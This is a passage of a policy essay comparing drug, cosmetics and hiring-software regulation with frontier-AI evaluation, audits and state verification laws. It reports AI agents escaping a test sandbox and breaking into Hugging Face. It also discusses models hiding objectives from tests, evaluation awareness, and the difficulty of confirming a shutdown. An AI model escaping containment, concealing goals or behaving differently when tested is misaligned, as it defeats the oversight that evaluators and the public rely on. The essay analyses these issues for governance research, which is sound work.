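Requiring two trials makes a lucky result much less likely. By the usual convention, a trial counts as positive if chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, no more than one time in 20. A useless drug therefore has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. But if a company ran ten trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two, the chance that both would be positive is about 1 in 40, so the regulator needs to know about every trial, including the failures. New rules in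 1963 helped by requiring companies to file their plans with the FDA before testing a drug on people.

By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of roughly 3,400 products effective for at least one use, according to agency figures in the FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Junod says the review removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations, which is around three in ten, far above the panels' 7 per cent. Some of the removed drugs may have worked, since a company could easily decide that an old, cheap drug did not justify the cost of new trials, and the industry had warned of a shortage of investigators to run them.

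The review is still unfinished. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone tablets in May 2026, and a few cases remain open, including one on amphetamines. The drugs in those cases may stay on the market in the meantime.

### What the law added

Robert O'Neill joined the FDA as a statistician in 1971, when it had about ten statisticians with doctorates. In *Promoting the Science of Regulatory Statistics in Support of Regulatory Decisionmaking*, O'Neill (2013) remembers having no guidance, no process and little history to build on. By 2013 the drug centre's statistical programme had about 160 statisticians.

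The early reviewers found that many trials had no written protocol and hardly any had a statistical plan. FDA staff published hundreds of critiques of old studies. In the late 1970s the agency worked with outside advisers and industry on nearly 30 guidelines for testing particular kinds of drugs, such as those for ulcers, depression and angina. Companies came to accept that they should name a trial's endpoint, the outcome by which they would judge the drug, before seeing any results. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever one looked best.

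Industry hired statisticians too. Burke (2021), in *The changing landscape of the pharmaceutical statistician*, reports that a mainly British association of drug industry statisticians grew from 47 members in 1977 to over 1,100 in 2004. Membership is a rough measure of hiring, because a new association would also attract statisticians already working in the industry.

Other factors besides the 1962 amendments helped improve drug trials. American funding for medical and scientific research rose from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968. O'Neill also credits a series of public health crises and, from the 1990s, fees paid by drug companies. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that work at the National Cancer Institute was critical to the FDA's view of testing in phases. The trial method would have kept improving without the amendments. But 16 years after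 Hill's trial began, companies were still selling drugs on the strength of testimonials, and it is hard to see what else would have ended that practice so quickly. The law made the trial method unavoidable, and the FDA defined the method in writing and had staff who could tell when a company had done it badly.

### Europe's deadlines for cosmetics

The EU first tried to end animal testing for cosmetics with a 1993 law that would have banned the sale of products with animal-tested ingredients from 1998. The law allowed a delay if alternatives were not ready, and the EU postponed the ban to 2000 and then to 2002.

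In 2003 the EU set fixed dates for ending animal tests on cosmetics. It banned tests within the EU on finished products from September 2004 and on ingredients from March 2009. From March 2009 it also banned the sale of new cosmetics whose ingredients had been tested on animals anywhere in the world to comply with the cosmetics law. It delayed the sales ban until March 2013 for the effects hardest to test without animals, which were repeated-dose toxicity (harm from long-term use), reproductive toxicity, and the way the body absorbs and clears a chemical. The EU counted skin sensitisation (developing an allergy) as a repeated-dose effect. None of these dates depended on whether a substitute existed, so this was a technology-forcing rule.

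The table compares the dates of the sales ban with the dates when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted non-animal methods. OECD member countries accept one another's safety data if the tests follow OECD guidelines.

| Health effect | Sales ban | OECD non-animal method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion (permanent damage) | March 2009 | April 2004 | 5 years early |
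| Skin irritation (reversible damage) | March 2009 | July 2010 | 16 months late |
| Skin sensitisation | March 2013 | First partial tests February 2015, a combined method June 2021 | 2 and 8 years late |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | March 2013 | No full replacement | More than 13 years late |
| Reproductive toxicity | March 2013 | No full replacement | More than 13 years late |

### Where replacements arrived

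The old test for corrosion and irritation used the shaved skin of rabbits. In the new one, a technician puts the chemical on a thin sheet of lab-grown human skin cells, rinses it off, and later adds a dye that changes colour in living cells. If the treated sheet has no more than half the cell activity of an untreated one, the chemical counts as an irritant. Researchers learned to grow such sheets in the 1970s and used them to treat burns. L'Oréal and MatTek, an American company, had skin models before the EU set its dates in 2003.

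Someone still had to show that the sheets gave the right answers. The European Commission had set up a validation centre, ECVAM, in 1991. A developer first wrote a protocol and other laboratories practised it. Several laboratories then tested the same chemicals without knowing what they were, and independent scientists reviewed the results before regulators considered adopting the method. In the irritation study, three laboratories tested 58 chemicals. In 2007 ECVAM's scientific committee accepted L'Oréal's model, EpiSkin, as a replacement for the rabbit test. MatTek's model missed too many irritants at first and got the same approval in 2008, after its protocol was changed.

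Sensitisation was harder because an allergy involves the immune system. In 2012 the OECD published an account of how the allergy develops. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin, skin cells react, immune cells called dendritic cells become active, and finally T cells multiply. Companies had been developing tests for the first three steps. Procter & Gamble's test measures whether the chemical binds to short protein fragments. A Swiss fragrance company's test uses skin cells that glow when they react, and a test from the Japanese companies Kao and Shiseido detects changes on the surface of immune cells.

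No single test was good enough to replace the established test on mice, which measures the T cells directly. In one of the methods the OECD adopted in 2021, two matching results out of three decide whether a chemical is a sensitiser. Procter & Gamble published its test in 2004. It became an OECD guideline 11 years later, and part of a method that could replace the mouse test six years after that.

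### Where they did not

In a repeated-dose study, researchers give animals a chemical every day for weeks or months, and pathologists then examine the animals' organs. Harm may appear anywhere in the body. For instance, the liver may turn a harmless chemical into one that damages the kidneys, and a test on kidney cells alone would not reveal this. Reproductive studies also have to detect effects on fertility and the developing fetus.

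In 2011 experts assembled by the Commission estimated that fully replacing the sensitisation tests would take another seven to nine years. They could not give a date for repeated-dose or reproductive toxicity. The EU had spent about €238 million on alternatives between 2007 and 2011. In 2011 the Commission and the cosmetics industry also began a joint programme on repeated-dose toxicity, SEURAT-1, to which each contributed €25 million.

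When the final ban took effect in March 2013, companies could still use animal data from before the deadline, choose ingredients with a long record of use, or argue that too little of a chemical would enter the body to matter. They could also use ingredients that other laws had required someone to test. In 2023 the General Court ruled that the EU's general chemicals law could require animal tests on two sunscreen ingredients used only in cosmetics. A company could therefore comply without a replacement for the hardest tests, most easily by avoiding new ingredients.

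The law probably deserves some credit for the skin tests. The companies that developed them sold cosmetics or ingredients in Europe, and losing the rabbit test gave them a good reason to pay for an alternative. But the same law and industry, with much more public money, did not produce a replacement for the whole-body tests.

### Does testing need a causal theory?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the analogy between AI and regulated products fails at a more basic level. It holds that a test predicts future performance only if a causal theory connects the two. In its first example, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should protect them at any lower speed, because force equals mass times acceleration. In its second, dosing by body weight lets regulators use results from patients of one weight to predict the effects on future patients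 of similar weight.

Stanovsky and colleagues say deep learning has no such theory. A neural network uses whatever patterns help it in training, including accidental ones. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on six requests, some of them dangerous. Every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", so a toy that refuses any request containing that word gets a perfect score. The toy might still explain how to build a bomb to a child who leaves the word out. They conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. They would require human oversight for high-risk uses and warning labels for the rest.

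Drug trials are a poor example for this argument. A randomised trial is useful largely because it works without a causal theory of the drug. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, a large enough difference between the groups is evidence that the drug caused it, even if nobody knows how. None of the FDA's five criteria requires a mechanism. Doctors had many theories before 1962, and one witness at the Senate hearings reminded the committee that doctors had trusted leeches for hundreds of years.

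Good theories have also misled doctors. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so cardiologists gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a large randomised trial reported in 1989, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on placebo.

Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate the objection that drugs and cars are uncertain too. They answer that when a regulated product causes harm, scientists can correct their causal theory, whereas deep learning has no such theory to correct. But thalidomide, their own example of a regulatory failure, suggests that regulators can improve testing before scientists can explain the harm. Regulators responded with stricter testing in the 1960s, and scientists did not identify the protein through which the drug causes birth defects until 2010.

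Even the car example is weaker than it looks, because the equation was right but left out the airbag. Carmakers designed early airbags to restrain an unbelted adult man in a 30 mph crash. NHTSA estimates that airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children.

The objection is stronger if it concerns sampling. Trial patients resemble future patients in ways that matter, since they have the same organs and disease. A regulator could similarly sample a chatbot's work by drawing conversations at random from real use. If 30,000 of them contained no harmful answer, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 conversations would contain one, without knowing anything about the network. The toy's six requests were not a random sample of what children ask.

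But 1 in 10,000 could still mean 1,000 harmful answers a day from a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day. The figure also doesn't cover someone who keeps rewording a request until it works. At 1 in 10,000 per attempt, a program that tried 10,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of success. And before release, a developer has no real use to sample. Drug companies deal with this by starting with a few dozen people and moving up to several thousand. An AI developer could release a model in stages, but that would be little help if the first serious failure was a catastrophe.

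Models can also adapt to the test. Stanovsky and colleagues note that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark may fit it to the benchmark's quirks. Drug companies could similarly run extra trials until one succeeds, so regulators ask for fresh patients, endpoints chosen in advance and a record of every trial. AI evaluators could adopt similar rules. They have fewer ways to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, which has no equivalent when a trial measures a drug's effect on the liver.

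The cosmetics ban shows when testers need a causal theory. Animal tests don't require one, because a pathologist can see that a rat's kidneys have failed without knowing why. Once scientists had to replace the animal with cells in a dish, they needed to know which parts of the body mattered and how they interacted. They knew this well enough for skin damage, learned it for allergies, and still don't know it for harm from months of exposure. Similarly, an AI evaluator who runs the actual model on the actual job can manage without much theory, and can repeat the test thousands of times. An evaluator who uses a harmless stand-in for a dangerous act, as Barnett and Thiergart described, needs a reason to think a model failing at the stand-in would also fail at the dangerous act.

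### When approval suits AI

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell accept that testing can work without a complete theory. They ask what else is needed for an approval system, in which a regulator judges the results of required tests. Companies run more tests under such a system because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than they would set themselves. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. This supports the idea that a testing requirement can get better tests funded, but Carpenter and Ezell think it depends on conditions that drug regulation meets and frontier AI mostly does not.

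| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A specific molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools after approval |
| Known companies | The sponsor that files the application | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable harms | Known ones, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Some that nobody has listed, or whose probability nobody can estimate |
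| Visible testing | Companies need permission for human trials | Developers can test privately and report selectively |
| Control over unapproved products | Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies help to police the market | Development can move to a country with weaker rules |

They consider enforcement and measuring harm the greatest obstacles, and measuring harm perhaps the more important of the two. Measurement is also a problem for Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification, because one of his four risks, loss of control, is hard to measure. Enforcement may be easier than the table suggests. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it, though they would be less likely to notice someone modifying an existing model.

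Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The federal government could act against mislabelled drugs from 1906, but it did not review the safety of new drugs until 1938 or their effectiveness until 1962. Better pharmacology and statistics made each step more workable. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulators to learn in a similar way from reporting rules and voluntary evaluations. Even with its long experience, the FDA has had trouble keeping up. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

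The main risk of learning this way is that the lessons may come from disasters. Congress required safety reviews only after the poisonous solvent, and proof of effectiveness only after thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms could be hard to recover from, which may justify stricter rules before regulators know how to write them well.

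## Hiring audits in New York City and the EU AI Act

Carpenter and Ezell expected AI regulators to begin with reporting rules and learn from them. New York City began that way with hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that judge candidates with certain tools must pay for a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The European Union's much more ambitious AI Act of 2024 requires accuracy, robustness and human oversight from systems in many sensitive uses, but in 2026 the EU postponed those requirements before they took effect. Neither law has done much for testing tools so far, for different reasons.

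### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers software that selects or scores people for a job or promotion. The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 80 of the men and 50 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 40 and 25 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.40, or 0.625. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

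American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The software in the example falls well below 0.8, but an employer would comply with Local Law 144 just by publishing the figure. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has confirmed that employers need not act on an audit's results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

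The ratio is easy to calculate but can miss a great deal. When software gives scores instead of choosing people, auditors count how many in each group scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are 16 men and 4 women, and the employer interviews only those 20, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.25. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks people who can do the job, so software that chose at random would have a ratio close to 1.

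In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from the first 16 months of New York City's hiring-audit law, 116 audits in 44 reports. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same chance of beating the median, so the ratio between groups' rates comes out near 1 however the real software behaves.

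In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, which makes the ratios uncertain. Suppose software passes 40 per cent of men and 36 of the 100 women who stated their sex, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 36 out of 150, or 24 per cent, and their ratio would be 0.6. If it passed all 50, the ratio would be about 1.43. Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this wherever they could, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

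### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Each student spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about the software. Eleven employers had published both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect shops, warehouses or restaurants.

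The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such software and others may have decided that theirs is exempt. The department treats software as covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a software score at 40 per cent, and an interview and a work sample at 30 each, has to buy an audit, but one that uses the same software and weights the score at 33 per cent, the interview at 34 and the work sample at 33 does not. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, an earlier draft would have covered most such tools.

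Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders cannot see how they decided. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

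Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 in published audits. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

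An employer with a bad result has good reason to hide it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for anyone suing the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the fine. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers tell their clients it is safer to break Local Law 144.

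### Enforcement

The city mostly waited for complaints, but applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, let alone whether the law covers it. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reposted the comptroller's summary, says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

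The city promised improvements and now has more staff to make them. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists that the department announced in September 2026 to help build its cases. That autumn, the department also published a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm workers. Its largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay.

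### Why nobody built a better test

The law created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half of the reports. The law also led to at least one new piece of software. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their auditing company, Eticas, built to help employers comply. Eticas adapted its broader auditing method to the law's minimum tests. It already had a more thorough product, but the law gave customers a reason to buy the narrower one.

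Better tests would also have required access that auditors lacked. Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see how the model works or what data it was trained on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wants more than a spreadsheet of results has to negotiate for it, and is probably competing for clients with auditors who don't ask for more.

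Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers in New York but not software companies based elsewhere. The law places the duty to audit on the employer, which cannot inspect the model's internals. The vendor could find out why its model favours one group and retrain it, but the law does not require it to. This arrangement was unlikely to produce debugging tools, because the vendor, which could use them, did not have to pass any test.

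Nobody checked the auditors' methods either. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Auditors' calculations also varied. A ratio measured against the most-selected group cannot exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

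Laws against discriminatory results might give employers a stronger reason to look for causes. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York State added a similar rule to its human rights law in December 2025, though President Trump has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. An employer who may have to pay for a biased result could use a tool that explains it. But the same liability gives employers even more reason not to publish an audit.

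### What Europe's high-risk rules demand

The EU's AI Act calls hiring software high-risk. The category includes other listed uses, such as school admissions, welfare decisions and policing, and also AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must:

- manage its risks throughout its life, and test it against measures and thresholds set in advance
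- check the training and test data for errors and bias
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- give users clear instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

These duties address several weaknesses of New York's law. They fall on the company that makes the software, which can examine and change it. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, which could help with the missing information. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

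The Act's requirements are much less exact than the limits in the American crash standard. The provider chooses the measures and thresholds and judges what level of accuracy is appropriate. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the Act treats explainability as essential but specifies no technique for achieving it.

For most listed uses, the provider also checks the system. Article 43 of the Act requires an outside assessment only for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for products that already needed one under other laws. Verma and colleagues, however, describe notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU countries appoint to assess products, as evaluating high-risk systems generally. A company that makes hiring software assesses its own product against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. New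 York, by contrast, required an independent examiner but set no pass mark.

### The missing standards and the Omnibus

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the details to technical standards. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The first public consultation on a draft, which covered how a provider should manage quality, began in October 2025.

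Part of the delay was procedural. The Commission made its request a year before lawmakers finished the Act, so the committees began with a text that was still changing. The committees also work by consensus among volunteer experts, many from the companies that will have to comply.

The harder problem was that standards normally record what competent engineers already do. DO-178B could do this for aircraft software because companies had been writing and testing such software for years. Verma and colleagues find no comparable body of practice in AI auditing, which has no standard tools or measures, and developers who move quickly between projects often treat documentation as optional. Many existing AI standards also dealt mainly with risks to the organisation using the system, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A committee can describe how to keep a risk register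 much more easily than it can specify how accurate hiring software must be, or how to show that a tired recruiter will notice its mistakes.

In November 2025, nine months before the main deadline, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with two final dates in case that took too long. Lawmakers kept the two dates but removed the requirement for the Commission's confirmation. The Omnibus took effect in late July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

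| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products the EU already regulates | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU banned animal testing of cosmetics without waiting for better tests, but that ban was worthwhile even if no replacement arrived, because it spared animals. A duty to test hiring software protects applicants only if the test detects problems, so the case for waiting for better tests is stronger for hiring software.

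Delay still puts companies that prepared early at a disadvantage, because they spent money that their rivals saved, much as the judges in the exhaust case had feared for Ford. Both groups now have reason to doubt the next deadline. The high-risk rules do not yet apply to anyone, so it is too early to judge what companies would build under them. But two years' notice of binding duties and large fines did not produce an agreed set of tests.

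### Duties for general-purpose models

The duties on general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, did begin on time. Since August 2025, companies releasing such models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on sale before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act places additional duties on providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does so. Anthropic's framework later used the same computing threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the models misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models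 from theft.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Signatories must test for each of these risks and give their testers a version of the model with few safeguards. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

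Because the requirement is tied to the "state of the art", it rises as methods improve, which avoids the mistake NHTSA made when it wrote one crash-test dummy's drawings into law. It could spread a good test quickly, since a company would find it hard to defend ignoring a better published method. But it does not oblige anyone to invent that method. Developers have a reason to leave the inventing to others, because a developer that devises a harsher test may be the first that has to pass it.

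The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million, more than 1,000 times the most that a New York employer could pay in a year for one violation of Local Law 144. The Commission can therefore enforce the rule, but it has not had these powers long enough to show how strictly it will interpret "state of the art". In 2025 it also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models, including by supplying tools to evaluate them.

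### The access that evidence needs

A strict regulator would still need evidence that could settle the question. Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that current laws often rely on evidence that cannot. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call the difference between the access a law's evidence assumes and the access outside evaluators have the "audit gap". They rated 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, using a scale with five levels of access:

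1. Behavioural: putting questions to the model and reading its answers.
2. Outside-the-box: also reading the developer's documents.
3. Grey-box: seeing some of what happens inside the model.
4. White-box: having the full model, its training data and the training process.
5. State-embedded: inspecting it with a government's legal powers.

They estimated the level of access needed to produce the evidence accepted under each instrument. They compared this with the highest level that four established evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

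| Rating | Meaning | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Evaluators already have enough access | 0 |
| Green/amber | Enough for some claims | 1 (Singapore's AI Verify) |
| Amber | Special access arrangements could close the gap | 16, including the EU's general-purpose duties and the Code of Practice |
| Red | Evaluators do not have the necessary access in practice | 3 (the EU's high-risk rules and two California bills, one of them vetoed) |
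| Not rated | | 1 (a UN resolution) |

The ratings are less reliable than they appear in the table. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They concede that deciding what access evaluators should have is partly a value judgment. Their text refers to four red ratings, but the table has three, apparently because they counted the vetoed bill twice. They also say that California's SB 53, which became law, has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

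A more serious problem is that the colours don't follow the paper's own rule. Eight of the amber instruments, including the Code of Practice, assume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so they should be green. SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose duties have the same access code, but one is red and the other amber. Seth and Sankarapu explain the red rating by saying that tests and documents cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives. But that concerns whether a claim can be proved, while the rule concerns whether evaluators have the access that the accepted evidence assumes. The claim is also partly their own reading of the law, which requires a developer to publish its risk assessment. They infer that a meaningful assessment would have to rule out hidden objectives. They acknowledge that many regulators deliberately settle for a well-documented process because nobody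 can offer certainty.

Their underlying argument, which doesn't depend on the colours, is that a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so good behaviour in tests cannot prove the objective is absent. They accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or how often it makes a certain error. They also point to the AI Act's requirement that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The Act sets no standard for explanations of that output, so a provider could supply a heat map meant to show which words most influenced an answer, even if the map misrepresents how the model reached it.

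If regulators accept a heat map, providers may stop there, as the alignment researchers feared would happen with any test written into law too early. Seth and Sankarapu also suggest that later laws tend to accept whatever evidence earlier ones did, but they do not claim to have shown this.

They do not propose a mandate, because they consider methods for looking inside models too immature. They would instead add three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary testing that already happens. For a claim such as "this model refuses to help make biological weapons", the developer would supply:

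- A linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect from the model's internal activity whether a request concerns such weapons.
- An activation patching result, which replaces the activity in parts of the model to find the ones on which refusal depends.
- A comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An outside verifier would reproduce all three kinds of evidence on secure hardware that keeps the model secret, with a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if it was a failure. An independent body would set the minimum scores in advance. The probe, for example, would have to rank a relevant request above an irrelevant one at least 95 per cent of the time. Requiring all three would make cheating harder, although Seth and Sankarapu admit that a developer could train a model to look good on all of them.

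Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could now run the probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Current secure hardware cannot handle full patching on models above 405 billion parameters. The before-and-after comparison requires the model from before safety training, which developers are reluctant to share. If the pilot cannot produce reproducible results, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

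## Independent audits of frontier models in the United States

Seth and Sankarapu based their ratings on the access outside evaluators had in 2024 and 2025, when developers set the terms. In 2026, several American states passed laws about these evaluators, the biggest developers promised them much deeper access, and donors and investors gave them far more money. The year is therefore a test of whether required testing produces better tools, but an imperfect one, because nearly all the legal duties begin in 2027 or later.

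### What the states require, and when

Most of the new laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies of experts that a government licenses to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the states that have acted. The table adds two disclosure laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

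| Law | What it does | When |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Follows the model of SB 53 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers undergo a yearly outside audit on catastrophic risk | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates IVOs, but nobody has to use one | Criteria by May 2027, designations by 2028 |
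| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state | By 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state may pick up to five IVOs for a pilot | Passed May 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | Enacted April 2026 |

SB 53 lets developers design their own safety work but requires them to disclose it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that these disclosures should supply evidence for later rules, much as Casper and colleagues recommended. It also says the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

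Of the laws Kalkar and colleagues list, only Illinois's requires a developer to have an audit. Under California's SB 813, an organisation can earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire it. Governor Gavin Newsom has tried to speed up the process. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that his September executive order set the May 2027 date for the criteria and told the responsible agency to finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 2027.

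The order followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law's "critical safety incidents" centre on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks arising outside an evaluation, and these agents were inside one. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

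According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, Newsom asked a group of experts to consider on-site auditors, outside verification of developers' safety filings, and a "kill switch" that an independent verification organization would test regularly. The four experts reported on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says they proposed licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who lose their independence or competence, and shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They also suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers choose. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that independent testing would cover training and development as well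 as deployment. These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until they returned on 7 December.

The shutdown proposal gives engineers a clearer target than most proposals do. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can stop a model in an emergency, and an outsider could watch and time the demonstration. Showing that no copy was still running somewhere else would be harder.

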